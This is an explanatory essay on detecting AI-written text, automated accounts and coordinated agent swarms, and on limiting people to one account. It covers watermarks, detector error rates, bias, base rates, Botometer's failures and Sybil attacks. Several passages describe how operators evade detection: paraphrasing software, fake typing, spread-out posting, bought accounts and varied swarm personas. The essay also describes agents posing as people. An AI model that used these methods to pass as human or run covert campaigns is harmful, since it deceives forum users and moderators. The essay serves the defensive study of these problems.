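Some human writing is predictable too, so a threshold that works for one kind of text can fail for another. In *Different Time, Different Language*, Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026) found that Czech thesis abstracts from before ChatGPT were almost as predictable as GPT-4o's imitations of Czech newspapers and books. The real newspapers and books were much less predictable than either. Binoculars, a free detector, tries to correct for such differences by comparing how two related models rate the same text.

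Most commercial detectors are trained classifiers. The developer collects human-written texts, has language models write a close match for each, and trains a neural network to tell them apart. Because the two versions share a topic and format, the network has to learn differences in the writing itself. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) describes this method of training for Pangram, the detector that the EA Forum uses for its automatic labels. Its rival GPTZero also uses a neural network trained on large collections of human and AI texts.

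Classifiers can work because each model writes in a distinctive way. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to identify which of five chatbots had written a response. It was right 97.1 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. Shuffling the words hardly reduced its accuracy, so much of the difference between models was in the words they used, regardless of order. The test included no human writing, but it suggests why a detector trained on one model's text may not recognise text from another.

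Watermarks work differently, because the model's maker has to add them while the model is writing. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) introduced the best-known scheme. Before the model picks each token, the software uses the preceding tokens to divide the vocabulary at random into a green list and a red list. It then makes the green tokens somewhat more likely. Readers shouldn't notice anything, but someone who knows how the software makes the lists can reconstruct them and count the green tokens. *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the test:

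z = (g − γT) / √(γ(1 − γ)T)

T is the number of tokens in the text, g is how many of them are green, and γ (gamma) is the share of the vocabulary on the green list. The top of the fraction is the number of green tokens beyond what chance would produce, and the bottom is the typical size of chance variation. A common threshold is a z-score of 4, and *REMARK-LLM* (2023) gives the probability of unmarked text scoring that high as about 3 in 100,000.

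Suppose half the vocabulary is green, and 65 percent of the tokens in a watermarked text are green. An answer of 200 tokens, or about 150 words, would have 130 green tokens where chance would give 100, so z is 4.2 and the answer passes the threshold. A comment of 40 tokens would have 26 where chance would give 20, so z is only 1.9, which about 3 percent of unmarked comments would reach. The maker can make the watermark detectable in shorter texts by favouring green tokens more strongly, but this can make the writing worse.

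Watermarks have a big advantage over other detection methods, because their makers can calculate in advance how often they will wrongly flag human text, and the test doesn't depend on how formal or fluent the writer is. But a watermark helps only if the model's maker applies it. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) points out that all the major models would need one, since people could otherwise switch to a model without it. Someone who runs a downloaded model can also leave the watermark out, because they control the software that picks the tokens. The EU's marking rules may make watermarks more common, but a missing watermark still won't show that a person wrote the text.

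### What no detector can do with a single text

Sadasivan and colleagues also proved a limit that applies to every detector and depends on the total variation distance (TV) between human and AI writing. TV is the largest gap that any test can achieve between the share of AI texts it flags and the share of human texts it flags. It is 0 if people and models write exactly the same things equally often, and 1 if they never write the same text.

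A detector that wrongly flags 1 percent of human texts can therefore catch at most 1 percent plus TV of the AI texts. Applying the same reasoning to every possible threshold gives a limit on the AUROC, which is the chance that a detector ranks a random AI text above a random human one:

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

| TV | Highest possible AUROC | Most AI texts a detector can catch if it wrongly flags 1% of human texts |
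|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68 | 21% |
| 0.8 | 0.5 + 0.8 − 0.32 = 0.98 | 81% |

A detector with an AUROC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. Sadasivan and colleagues expected TV to shrink as models improved, which would make detection steadily harder. The formula is correct, but it doesn't give the value of TV, which differs between models and kinds of text. TV would be close to zero for a reply that just says "Thanks!"

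Models have become far more capable since 2023, but in longer texts they evidently still write quite differently from people. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) tested how well Pangram could distinguish scientific abstracts published between 2013 and 2015 from versions reworded by Gemini 3 Flash. Its AUROC was 0.98, so by the formula, TV for those texts must have been at least about 0.8.

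Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that the limit is much less severe if a detector can examine many texts from the same source. For n independent texts, the distance between the two sources approaches 1 exponentially fast:

TVₙ ≈ 1 − e^(−nI)

Here I measures how much human and AI writing differ, and it is above zero unless the two are identical. In one experiment with older models, a detector's AUROC rose from 0.73 to 0.97 when it was given two texts instead of one. That is an unusually large gain from one extra text, but the principle that more text improves detection is sound.

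A moderator can learn much more from an account's whole history than from one short comment. Suppose a weak test flags 60 percent of AI-written comments and 40 percent of human ones. The test is nearly useless for judging a single comment. But if a moderator applies it to 100 comments from each account and suspects the accounts with more than 50 flags, the moderator will wrongly suspect about 2 percent of the human accounts and miss about 3 percent of the AI ones.

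This calculation assumes that the test's mistakes are independent. Chakraborty and colleagues showed that a detector needs more texts when the texts depend on each other, as comments by one person do. If the test flags someone because they write formally, it will flag most of what they write, and a longer history will only make the wrong answer look more certain. An account may also mix a person's own comments with text pasted from a chatbot. A new account has no history, although its behaviour may provide other clues.

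### Tests on longer texts

Several recent tests have found that the leading commercial detectors rarely flag human-written texts of a few hundred words. Nakajima and Mizuno gave Pangram 5,000 scientific abstracts from before ChatGPT, and it flagged one (*Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, 2026). Isley, Gaebler and Goel ran GPTZero on essays from nearly 7,500 applications to an American master's programme, and it flagged almost none of those from before ChatGPT (*AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, 2026). In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), neither detector flagged any of 200 human-written texts, including Reddit posts, though a sample that small can't rule out a false-positive rate of 1.5 percent.

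The detectors' ability to catch AI writing varies much more. Nakajima and Mizuno had 23 versions of language models reduce abstracts to key points and then write new abstracts from them. Pangram missed 6.5 percent of the new abstracts by GPT-5 but 79.8 percent of those by Muse-Glimmer, a newer model from Meta. Newer models were not always harder to detect, since Pangram caught GPT-5 more often than several older models.

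To find out what causes such failures, Nakajima and Mizuno trained their own detectors and set them to wrongly flag 1 percent of human abstracts. Detectors trained only on a company's earlier models caught at least 85 percent of the abstracts from each of 18 later models, but only 26.6 percent of GPT-5's and 3.8 percent of Muse-Glimmer's. Of the 20 later models, these two also differed most from their predecessors in vocabulary. A detector can thus work well for a year and then fail when one company releases a new model.

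Retraining helps, but it doesn't remove the trade-off between catching AI text and wrongly flagging human text. Nakajima and Mizuno ran 23 detectors together, one for each model version. The detectors caught nearly all the AI text but flagged 11.9 percent of human abstracts. A single detector trained on all 23 versions flagged only 0.8 percent but missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's abstracts. At the end of September 2026, Pangram retired the version they had tested. Its current version may do better on these models, but the same problem could return with the next model release.

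Detectors also disagree with each other. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), which Pangram's makers co-wrote, compares Pangram with GPTZero on 1,000 news articles. GPTZero labeled as human 490 of the 500 articles that Pangram labeled human, but also 108 of the 500 that Pangram labeled AI-written. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) ranks seven detectors and gives Pangram the highest accuracy score, 0.982, compared with 0.909 for GPTZero. Originality.ai, another commercial detector, caught more AI text but also flagged more human text.

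Editing is harder to detect than writing from scratch. Karr and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash do different amounts of work on the abstracts from 2013 to 2015:

| What the model did | Flagged by Pangram | Flagged by GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0% |
| Reworded the abstract | 64% | 38% |
| Reworded the abstract after reading the article | 80% | 45% |
| Wrote a new abstract from the article | 97% | 84% |

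Karr and colleagues object that detectors can get people into trouble for acceptable AI editing. But they asked the model to improve the prose and make it sound more human, which goes well beyond correcting grammar. Many of the flags on the reworded abstracts would be justified on LessWrong, which counts text that a model has substantially revised as AI output. On a forum that lets members use a model to fix their English, however, a flag can't show whether a post broke the rules, because it can't show whether the ideas were the author's own.

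Pangram flagged 15 percent of unaltered abstracts published between 2023 and 2025, and GPTZero flagged 9 percent. Some of these abstracts were probably written with AI help, since neither detector flagged any of the older ones, but nobody knows how many.

Detectors do much worse when someone is trying to evade them. After Karr and colleagues ran the AI texts through software designed to disguise AI writing, both detectors caught fewer than 4 percent of them. So an undisguised AI answer from a well-meaning member is much easier to catch than one that an operator has disguised.

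### Short comments

A detector that averages over tokens has the same problem as an opinion poll with few respondents. With only ten tokens, one or two unusual words can change the result. Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, worked out how this affects wrong flags. If a detector's threshold wrongly flags a share α of human texts that are n₀ tokens long, then for texts of n tokens the share is

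1 − Φ(z√(n/n₀))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and z is the number of standard deviations that corresponds to α. A threshold that wrongly flags 1 percent of texts with 200 tokens would flag about 12 percent of texts with 50. The formula assumes that the average score of human writing stays the same at every length.

That was true of Binoculars, the best of the three free detectors they tested on encyclopedia articles, news and product reviews. They measured it both with a separate threshold for each text length, chosen to flag 5 percent of human texts, and with a single threshold chosen for 200-token texts.

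| Length in tokens | AI texts caught with a threshold for that length | Human texts wrongly flagged with the 200-token threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11% | 29% |
| 50 | 22% | 17% |
| 100 | 29% | 19% |
| 200 | 59% | 7% |

The other two detectors, by contrast, rarely flagged short human texts at the 200-token threshold, because they scored those texts as less predictable than long ones. Even with thresholds suited to the length, they caught less than 4 percent of ten-token AI texts. A comment such as "That fixed it, thanks" is even shorter, too short for any detector to classify reliably.

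Commercial detectors may well do better at every length, but most of the tests of Pangram and GPTZero used abstracts, essays or articles. *Machines in the Crowd?* (2025), a study of AI writing on Reddit, includes only posts and comments of at least 250 tokens because shorter ones are harder to classify reliably. *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026) reports that human texts wrongly flagged as AI by its detector averaged 221 words, while those correctly identified as human averaged 421. The most common length of a wrongly flagged text was 34 words.

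Janga and Zhan suggest that a detector should return "not enough text" at lengths where it can't catch a reasonable share of AI texts. A forum could adopt this easily, but it would get no verdict on most of its comments. Different kinds of text also need different thresholds. At 50 tokens, the same threshold wrongly flagged 13.2 percent of Wikipedia passages but only 0.8 percent of news passages, so a repair forum should test a detector on its own old posts before relying on it.

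### Practised human readers

*Detecting AI-Generated Text* (2024) summarises several early studies in which readers did about as well as chance at telling AI-written text from human writing. In one, teachers of English as a second language were right 61 percent of the time, and 67 percent after a little practice.

People who often use chatbots for writing seem to be much better at detecting AI-written text. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, paid people to judge nonfiction articles of under 1,000 words, half written by professionals and half by models from 2024. Four readers who rarely used chatbots, or never used them for writing, identified 57 percent of the AI articles but also mislabeled about half of the human ones as AI, yet they felt confident. Five people who often used chatbots for writing identified 93 percent of the AI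 articles and rarely mislabeled a human one. The majority vote of those five was wrong on only one of 300 articles.

The inexperienced readers tended to treat any neutral tone or unusual vocabulary as a sign of AI. The experienced ones looked for particular words that models overuse, formulaic structure and vague, optimistic endings. But one experienced reader, who relied too much on informality as a sign of human writing, went from detecting at least 87 percent of AI text with earlier models to 17 percent with OpenAI's o1-pro. People, like software, can fail to detect text from a new model.

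Five practised readers at $2 each would cost $10 per article, which a repair forum could afford for a serious dispute but not for every comment. A forum is more likely to depend on one hurried moderator. Isley and colleagues asked admissions officers to judge essays of 250 to 500 words, and the officers' AUROC was only 0.70, measured against GPTZero's verdicts. The officers also gave lower marks to essays they believed were AI-written, even after the researchers accounted for the quality of the writing and whether GPTZero had flagged it.

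### Who gets wrongly flagged

The best-known evidence that detectors are biased against non-native English speakers dates from 2023. Liang (2025), in *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing*, describes how he and his colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 English essays that people had written for TOEFL, a test for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61 percent of the essays as AI-written, and 89 of the 91 were flagged by at least one detector. The detectors made few mistakes on essays by American eighth-graders. This was probably because people with a limited vocabulary use more predictable words, which these detectors treated as a sign of AI.

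Bias against non-native writers doesn't appear in every language or with every detector. Al Ali and colleagues repeated the comparison in Czech with three kinds of detector, including a commercial one, and found no systematic bias. Learners' essays were less predictable than native speakers'. A small vocabulary makes writing more predictable, but grammatical mistakes make it less predictable, and they are common in Czech because its words have so many forms.

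In English, results depend heavily on the choice of detector. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) tested 13 free detectors on academic manuscripts written by non-native speakers between 2018 and 2022. Binoculars flagged almost none of them, while an old classifier flagged 93 percent and three of the simplest predictability tests flagged nearly all. Professional editing of the same manuscripts raised the AI scores from some detectors and lowered them from others. The data and one author came from an editing company. The study also had no comparison group of native writers, so it can't measure bias directly. But it shows that a free detector can be useless for the people most likely to be accused of using AI.

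The leading commercial detectors seem to have largely fixed the problem for long English texts. Isley and colleagues found no higher rate of wrong flags among international applicants or people who had taken a language test. Other groups have received less attention. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) reports that an old OpenAI detector flagged 1.9 percent of Reddit posts by people who were probably autistic, compared with 1.5 percent of other posts. The difference is small, and some of the posts may have been AI-written.

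Accurate detectors can still affect some groups more than others. In the 2025 applications, GPTZero flagged at least one essay from 69 percent of international applicants and 39 percent of domestic ones, probably because international applicants used AI more. If a repair forum deletes everything a detector flags, it will lose more answers from people who need help with English, like the Polish technician, even if every flag is correct.

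### Why most flags can be wrong

A detector's false positive rate is the share of human-written texts that it wrongly flags. A moderator needs to know something else, which is how many of the flagged texts are really AI-written. That also depends on the base rate, the share of all texts that are AI-written:

share of flags that are right = bc / (bc + (1 − b)f)

Here b is the base rate, c is the share of AI texts that the detector catches, and f is its false positive rate. Suppose a forum gets 10,000 comments and 5 percent are AI-written, about the figure Gilbert cites for Reddit. A detector that catches 95 percent of AI texts and wrongly flags 1 percent of human ones will flag 475 of the 500 AI comments and 95 of the 9,500 human comments.

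| Base rate | AI texts caught | False positive rate | Right flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 1% | 475 | 95 | 83% |
| 0.5% | 95% | 1% | about 48 | about 100 | 32% |
| 0.5% | 95% | 0.02% | about 48 | 2 | 96% |
| 5% | 59% | 5% | 295 | 475 | 38% |

In the second row, the detector has the same error rates as in the first, but about two thirds of its flags are wrong because so few comments are AI-written. The third row uses the false positive rate that Nakajima and Mizuno measured for Pangram. It shows why detector makers try so hard to avoid wrong flags, even if that means missing more AI texts. But that rate comes from polished scientific abstracts, and a forum shouldn't expect the same for comments. The last row uses the results for Binoculars at 200 tokens, where most flags would be wrong even at the higher base rate.

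Active members face the greatest risk of being wrongly flagged. Someone who writes 30 answers a day will get about two wrong flags a week if the false positive rate is 1 percent. A forum that banned people after one flag would soon lose the members who help the most.

A moderator can improve these odds by testing only posts that are suspicious for another reason, such as citing a manual that doesn't exist, because a larger share of those posts will be AI-written. This works less well if the only reason is that the post sounds like AI. The detector may react to the same features of the writing, so a positive result adds little evidence.

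### Wikipedia's filters and warnings

English Wikipedia gives the most weight to evidence of AI writing that people rarely produce by accident. Since August 2025, editors have been able to nominate suspected AI-written articles for quick deletion. Typical evidence includes made-up references and sentences that a chatbot addressed to its user, such as "Here is your Wikipedia article on".

Editors have also compiled a guide to weaker signs, including many em dashes, promotional words like "breathtaking", and curly quotation marks. None of these proves much. For example, many word processors insert curly quotation marks automatically. Wikipedia's guideline on AI writing warns that some people naturally write like a language model and that style alone doesn't justify sanctions. Editors should also consider whether the text follows Wikipedia's content policies and what else the person has written.

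Wikipedia's edit filters help editors decide which edits to check by comparing each edit with a set of conditions and recording any matches. Editors added a filter for possible AI-written text on 5 December 2025 and one for citations that may have come from a chatbot on 16 September 2026. A match gives editors a reason to open the cited sources and check whether they support the text.

English Wikipedia introduced a paste warning in September 2026, and it has applied to the other language editions since 8 October. Hidden data in the pasted text triggers the warning, so someone who merely writes like a chatbot won't see it. The warning can't detect how a person used the chatbot, so an editor who pastes in their own paragraph after a model has corrected its grammar may see it too, even though the guideline permits this use.

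### False accusations and appeals

Gilbert has seen AskHistorians members increasingly accuse each other of being bots or using AI. The forum does get AI-powered bots, but members rarely accuse them and more often accuse real experts, including a famous historian who had posted there for years. This fits Russell and colleagues' finding that inexperienced readers mistake a neutral tone and unusual words for signs of AI, since historians often write that way.

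Gilbert adds that many of the accused are disabled or are learning English, especially people from former Commonwealth countries. She gives no figures, so it's unclear how much more often they are accused. The moderators remove every public accusation, which spares the accused from defending themselves publicly and keeps threads about history from turning into arguments about authorship.

The moderators also make mistakes. They have banned real people they took for bots and accused people who hadn't used AI. The forum's policy permits some uses of AI and members can appeal, but Gilbert has seen people leave after a false accusation. An appeal can restore an account, but only people who care enough about the forum will make one, and regular members are more likely to do so than a newcomer whose first answer has just been removed.

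A gentler first message may reduce arguments over flagged posts. In *Forums that forbid AI content… How's it going?*, a discussion among people who run forums on the Discourse software, one administrator describes an AI agent that checks new members' topics for signs of AI writing. If it flags a topic, it politely explains why, links to the guidelines and suggests how to take part in the forum. Moderators can reverse the flag. The administrator says the system has been very accurate, saves a lot of time and has led to fewer arguments, but gives no numbers. Mistakes would be hard to count because some wrongly flagged newcomers will leave without telling anyone.

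## Detecting automated accounts and coordinated groups

A comment like "That fixed it, thanks" contains almost no evidence that a text detector can use. For years, platforms have also detected bots by when accounts post, where they connect from and which threads they reply in. An agent that uses an ordinary web browser can avoid leaving some of these traces, and much of the best remaining evidence comes from comparing accounts with each other.

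### What one account gives away

A program that posts 40 answers in a minute is easy to spot, and one that posts around the clock can stand out because people sleep. But an operator can tell an agent to wait ten minutes before each answer and to stop at midnight. *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (2026) lists posting rates among the simple measures that no longer work reliably. Reddit still checks how quickly an account tries to write or post, according to a TechCrunch report that Slashdot quotes.

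Forums used to catch bots by their data-centre network addresses. But an agent on its operator's laptop uses the operator's home connection, and the suspected agent HermeneuticMind reached Wikipedia through other people's home connections. Addresses and devices are now more useful for linking accounts to each other than for identifying bots. Thirty accounts on one laptop are suspicious even if each one looks normal. A shared address may be innocent, since hundreds of students in a dormitory may use the same one.

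In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) tested what else reveals an agent that uses a real browser. They built a website that recorded each visitor's browser settings, typing, scrolling and mouse movements. Seven agents, including OpenAI's Atlas and Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, and 56 students used the site to book flights, shop and reply to forum threads. Browser settings did little to distinguish agents that used the same browser, but the agents' behaviour was distinctive. Some pasted text instead of typing it, some kept deleting and retyping, and some jumped straight to a button without moving the mouse across the page. A classifier trained on the recordings detected all seven agents, while Cloudflare's bot detection, which many websites use, detected one.

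The classifier had already seen those seven agents doing those three tasks, and none was set up to avoid detection. An operator could add fake mouse movements and typing delays. People also paste in answers they dictated or wrote in a word processor, and some can't use a mouse. A sample of 56 undergraduates probably included few people who can't use a mouse, so a forum that relied on these signals could flag disabled members.

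*Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) describes a related test, in which a button appears only when the visitor's mouse passes over a panel. An agent that reads the page's code may press the button without first making it appear. An agent that works from screenshots is less likely to do this.

A long account history is less reassuring than it used to be, because people sell such accounts. 404 Media reported in 2024 that companies were buying Reddit accounts and using AI to post replies that would rank well on Google. An agent that takes over a bought account inherits its history of human posts. A sudden change in what the account posts may still give the agent away, for example if an account that discussed football for six years starts recommending sleep supplements.

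Votes are also cheap to buy. Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026) cites a seller that charges two cents per upvote, and estimates that about 40 cents' worth is enough to lift a planted post into the range that chatbots quote. A single vote from an agent in a browser looks like anyone else's, but a pattern can expose it, such as the same 20 accounts voting for the same posts week after week.

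### Reddit's numbers

Reddit said in March 2026 that it removes about 100,000 accounts a day, often before other users see them. On 16 June, Steve Huffman said Reddit's systems block up to 23 million spam views and cancel nearly 2 million inauthentic votes a day (PPC Land, 2026). Each blocked view is one time a user would have seen a piece of spam, so a single popular post can account for thousands.

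On 6 July, Reddit described the system behind some of these figures. The system checks for suspicious signals as soon as someone opens an account. If the account gets through and posts, the system uses language models to look for "highly subtle, coordinated patterns of fake behavior", as Reddit put it in a quote published by Social Media Today. Reddit said its improved systems had caught 25,000 spam posts and comments a day in the first quarter of 2026 and that users had seen 20 percent less spam. A Bloomberg story carried by The Star, a Malaysian newspaper, says the 20 percent drop was from a year earlier, while Engadget says it was from the previous three months.

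Users made over 2.2 billion posts and comments in the second half of 2025, according to a TorrentFreak article on chat.macaw.me. That is about 12 million a day, so the 25,000 would be roughly one in 480.

None of these figures says how much Reddit misses, because

spam caught = all spam × share caught

Reddit could catch 25,000 posts a day by finding 90 percent of about 28,000 or 10 percent of 250,000. It attributed the growth in detected spam mainly to better tools rather than more spam, but outsiders can't check that from the counts. The company also sells advertisers access to human conversation, which gives it a reason to publish large removal figures and little reason to estimate publicly how many agents it missed.

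A platform could estimate what share of disguised agents its systems catch by running some of its own and counting how many are caught. The University of Zurich's experiment was an accidental test of this kind. Reddit removed about 20 of the 34 accounts before the moderators announced the experiment. Reddit's newer system might catch more.

Removals can also come too late to stop chatbots from citing a post. Shanzila Ahmed, whose firm ReachLLM gets chatbots to mention brands, told Bloomberg that ChatGPT had cited some of the firm's Reddit posts within a day. Reddit later removed some of them, and she responded by posting new content "so that even if it gets removed, there's new content that can get cited". Reddit's total still includes such removals, even though a chatbot has already repeated the recommendation.

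### Botometer and its false positives

Academics tried for years to count bots without a platform's help. Their usual tool was Botometer, which scored public Twitter accounts from 0 to 5 according to how much they resembled known bots. It used more than 1,000 features, including how often an account tweeted, when it was created and who shared its posts. Researchers typically collected the accounts discussing an election and reported the percentage scoring above 2.5 as the share of bots.

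In *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, Gallwitz and Kreil (2022) tested Botometer on accounts with known owners. In April 2018, it gave 47 percent of the members of the US Congress on Twitter a score above 2.5. A year later that figure was 0.4 percent, possibly because Botometer's developers had added those accounts to its training data as examples of people. But Botometer still flagged 12 percent of Nobel laureates and almost 18 percent of Reuters journalists as bots. It also missed 61 percent of the real bots in one public collection.

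They also found that the usual way of counting bots is circular. To decide from the evidence whether an account is a bot, a classifier has to assume how common bots are, and Botometer's standard score assumed that about half of all accounts were bots. Researchers then used the classifier's decisions to measure how common bots were. They could get almost any answer by moving the threshold.

One study reported that 9.9 percent of the Twitter followers of German political parties were bots during the 2017 election campaign. Gallwitz and Kreil repeated the analysis in 2019 with the same threshold and got 51.8 percent. They then read the posts of 109 flagged accounts, picked at regular intervals from the list. Across all the studies they checked, they inspected hundreds of supposed bots and found no automated accounts posing as people to sway opinion.

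*Twitter Spam and False Accounts Prevalence, Detection and Characterization* (2022) defends Botometer, citing an independent test in which it averaged over 90 percent accuracy on most collections of known bots. That figure is the share of bots it caught, so it doesn't contradict the other findings. If 5 percent of accounts are bots, a tool that catches 95 percent of them but flags 12 percent of people will flag more than twice as many people as bots.

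Reading the accounts by hand was a good check in 2019, when few programs could hold a conversation, but it is much weaker against an agent that writes as well as the Zurich accounts did.

### Ten accounts in the same twelve threads

Comparing accounts improves detection. *Beyond Disinformation* (2026) explains that this method assumes real users each differ somewhat, so a group whose members behave alike may have one operator. Ten accounts are very unlikely to behave alike by coincidence, though two might.

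Suppose a repair forum gets 600 new threads a month, and ten accounts each reply in 60 of them. If they choose threads independently and at random, each has a 1 in 10 chance of replying in any given thread. The chance that all ten reply in the same twelve given threads is about

(1/10)^(10 × 12) = 10⁻¹²⁰

A moderator who searches the whole forum for such a pattern is more likely to find one by chance. With 1,000 equally active members, there are about 10⁴⁸ ways to choose ten accounts and twelve threads. Even with that many combinations, the odds of finding one such group by chance are about 1 in 10⁷².

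Real people don't choose threads at random, though. Suppose the twelve threads are that month's only questions about heat pumps, and the ten accounts belong to enthusiasts who each answer 95 percent of such questions. The chance that all ten reply in all twelve is then 0.95¹²⁰, or about 1 in 470, which isn't remarkable on a site with many groups of enthusiasts. The overlap shows that the accounts have something in common, which could be a hobby. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) gives viral trends and memes as other innocent causes. A moderator would want to know whether the ten accounts also recommend the same brand or all joined in the same week.

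The operator can reduce the overlap by sending only three of the ten accounts to each of the twelve threads. Any two accounts would then share, on average, less than one extra thread. This would be very hard to notice, because two accounts this active would share about six threads by chance, give or take two. But the campaign would be less persuasive, because each homeowner would see three accounts recommending the product instead of ten.

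Many operators don't hide that they run several agents. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) looked for four signs of a shared operator on Moltbook: identical posts, matching posting times, numbered versions of one name, and agents that replied to themselves. Of 27,270 agents, 13.7 percent showed at least one sign. In the largest case, 136 agents posted the same command for creating a cryptocurrency token 2,411 times. Moltbook's agents have little reason to pose as strangers to each other, so the 13.7 percent figure is better evidence of how easily outsiders can find careless groups than of how many groups exist.

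### When the members differ

In their Science article, Schroeder and colleagues define a malicious AI swarm as a set of agents that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue a shared goal while varying what they write, adapt to people's reactions, need little human oversight and can work across several platforms. Detectors of coordination generally look for accounts too similar to be independent, but a careful operator could give each agent its own slang, interests and posting rhythm.

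In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) measured how much this helps. They took real messages from up to 195 public channels on Telegram, a messaging service, and added fake channels with posts written by a language model. Each fake channel published ten ordinary posts a day in the style of a real one, plus one or four posts pushing an invented story. Because the researchers planted the campaigns, they knew which channels a detector should find. In the table, an AUROC of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance.

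| What the detector compares | AUROC on an easy campaign | How the operator avoids it | AUROC afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical text | 1.00 | Rewords each post | 0.36–0.53 |
| Posting within the same two minutes | 0.95–0.97 | Spreads posts over six hours | 0.42–0.54 |
| Meaning of posts | 1.00 | Makes vague claims, once a day per channel | 0.87–0.94 |

A detector that looked for shared links worked perfectly until campaigns stopped using them. A detector that compared the meaning of posts was much more robust. It found every campaign that pushed its story four times a day, even when half the channels wrote in Russian and half in English.

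The quieter campaigns scored 0.87 to 0.94 but were still hard to find in practice. An analyst who checked the ten most suspicious channels would have found at most one planted channel on average, because some real channels resembled each other even more. For the hardest campaign, a threshold low enough to catch 80 percent of the planted channels also flagged about 17 percent of the real ones. Wrongly flagged channels made up 27 percent of those aligned with Iran but only 2 percent of Palestinian and Arab ones. Some groups were small, but a plausible explanation for the difference is that outlets that repeat the same sources look coordinated. Members of a repair forum who all learned from one manual could be wrongly flagged for the same reason.

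*Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) describes systems that analyze what posts mean together with how accounts are connected. These systems are harder to evade because an operator has to disguise both, but a platform still needs realistic campaigns to test them on.

Schroeder and colleagues suggest testing detectors on simulated networks full of AI agents. Antonakaki and Ioannidis built one, and every detector failed in it. On a measure of similarity in meaning, the ordinary simulated channels were about 40 times more alike than real ones, so the planted campaign no longer stood out. This is a serious problem for such tests. Forums may face a similar problem if they admit many honest agents that run on the same few models, because a hidden group would be harder to find among them.

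Some simulated channels also repeated the planted story after seeing it, and the detector flagged several of them. People persuaded by a campaign could likewise look like part of it.

### Who can see the evidence

Reddit can see network addresses, devices, individual votes and every account's full history, but its volunteer moderators mostly see what accounts post in public. In 2025 Reddit began letting users hide their posting history from their profiles, and PPC Land reports that moderators soon saw bot farms using the feature. Hiding post history doesn't affect Reddit's own detection, but it makes it difficult for a volunteer to notice that an account praising a company's heat pumps also praises its boilers in six other communities.

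Reddit gives moderators tools that identify likely spam accounts, a spokesperson said in Tech Newsday's *Reddit moderators say companies are using fake posts to influence AI*. Users also help each other identify suspicious accounts, and 404 Media mentions a subreddit for exposing them. But Ahmed told Bloomberg that chatbots had cited some of her clients after they created and moderated their own subreddits, which leaves nobody independent to check their posts there.

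An administrator who hosts a forum on their own server can see IP addresses and votes, but only for that forum. If a company puts one agent on each of 25 independent repair forums, each administrator sees one helpful newcomer and can't see the addresses or votes of the other 24.

Outside researchers can collect public posts on a large scale. *Crude, Commercial, and Self-Referential* (2026) analyses 734,173 coordinated Chinese-language accounts on X, formerly Twitter, which posted 495 million times in under two years. But without address or device data, researchers can rarely confirm who runs a group. They often test their detectors on accounts that a platform has already removed, which favours detectors that find what the platform would have found anyway. They don't always share their own evidence either. Gallwitz and Kreil obtained the list of supposed bots for only one published Botometer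 study.

Schroeder and colleagues want platforms to open their detection to public audits, give independent researchers access that protects users' privacy, and disclose promptly when they flag an account as possibly coordinated. Publishing everything would show operators what to change to avoid detection and would violate users' privacy. But Reddit could tell a moderator that ten accounts in a thread share a device without revealing whose device it is. The moderator could then read what the ten accounts had written, and Reddit could ask for proof that a person is behind each account.

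## Proof of personhood: limiting each person to one account

If Reddit asks ten suspicious accounts to prove that a person is behind each of them, one person may be able to pass all ten checks. To limit each person to one account, a forum also has to establish that the person has no other account there. This is much harder, because somebody has to keep track of who has already signed up.

### Why strangers can't prove that they are separate people

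The name "Sybil attack", for one party posing as many, comes from John Douceur's *The Sybil Attack*, a 2002 paper about networks of computers that know each other only through messages. Without a trusted authority, two accounts in such a network can prove that they are separate only by doing something that one party couldn't do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles at once. Douceur proved four limits on this approach, which would apply to a repair forum as follows:

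- If the slowest honest member's computer can pass the test, an operator with a computer ρ times as powerful can pass it as ρ members. A test that suits an old phone lets a server 500 times as fast open 500 accounts.
- If the forum tests accounts at different times, the number of fake accounts has no limit, because the operator can reuse the same computer for each one.
- If a newcomer can join once q members vouch for them, an operator with q accounts can vouch for as many more as they like.
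- If members test newcomers on their own schedules, even an operator with the slowest computer can pass as n/q members, where n is the number of honest members. With 3,000 members and three vouchers per newcomer, the operator can convince three members under one name, the next three under another, and so on, for 1,000 accounts.

Douceur concluded that a large network can't avoid these problems without a central authority. He also pointed out that some networks rely on one implicitly. A network that tells computers apart by IP address, for example, depends on the organisations that hand out addresses, and the protection can fail if they change how they do it. Forums that ask for a phone number have the same weakness, since anyone can now get virtual numbers cheaply.

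*A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* notes that an authority must give each party exactly one identity, and that Douceur offered no method for doing this. When the parties are people, the authority must be able to recognise someone who has already enrolled, ideally without learning what they later do online.

### A credential that reveals no name

Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, describe a way to do both. A personhood credential is a digital certificate that lets someone prove they are a person without revealing who they are. It could work like this:

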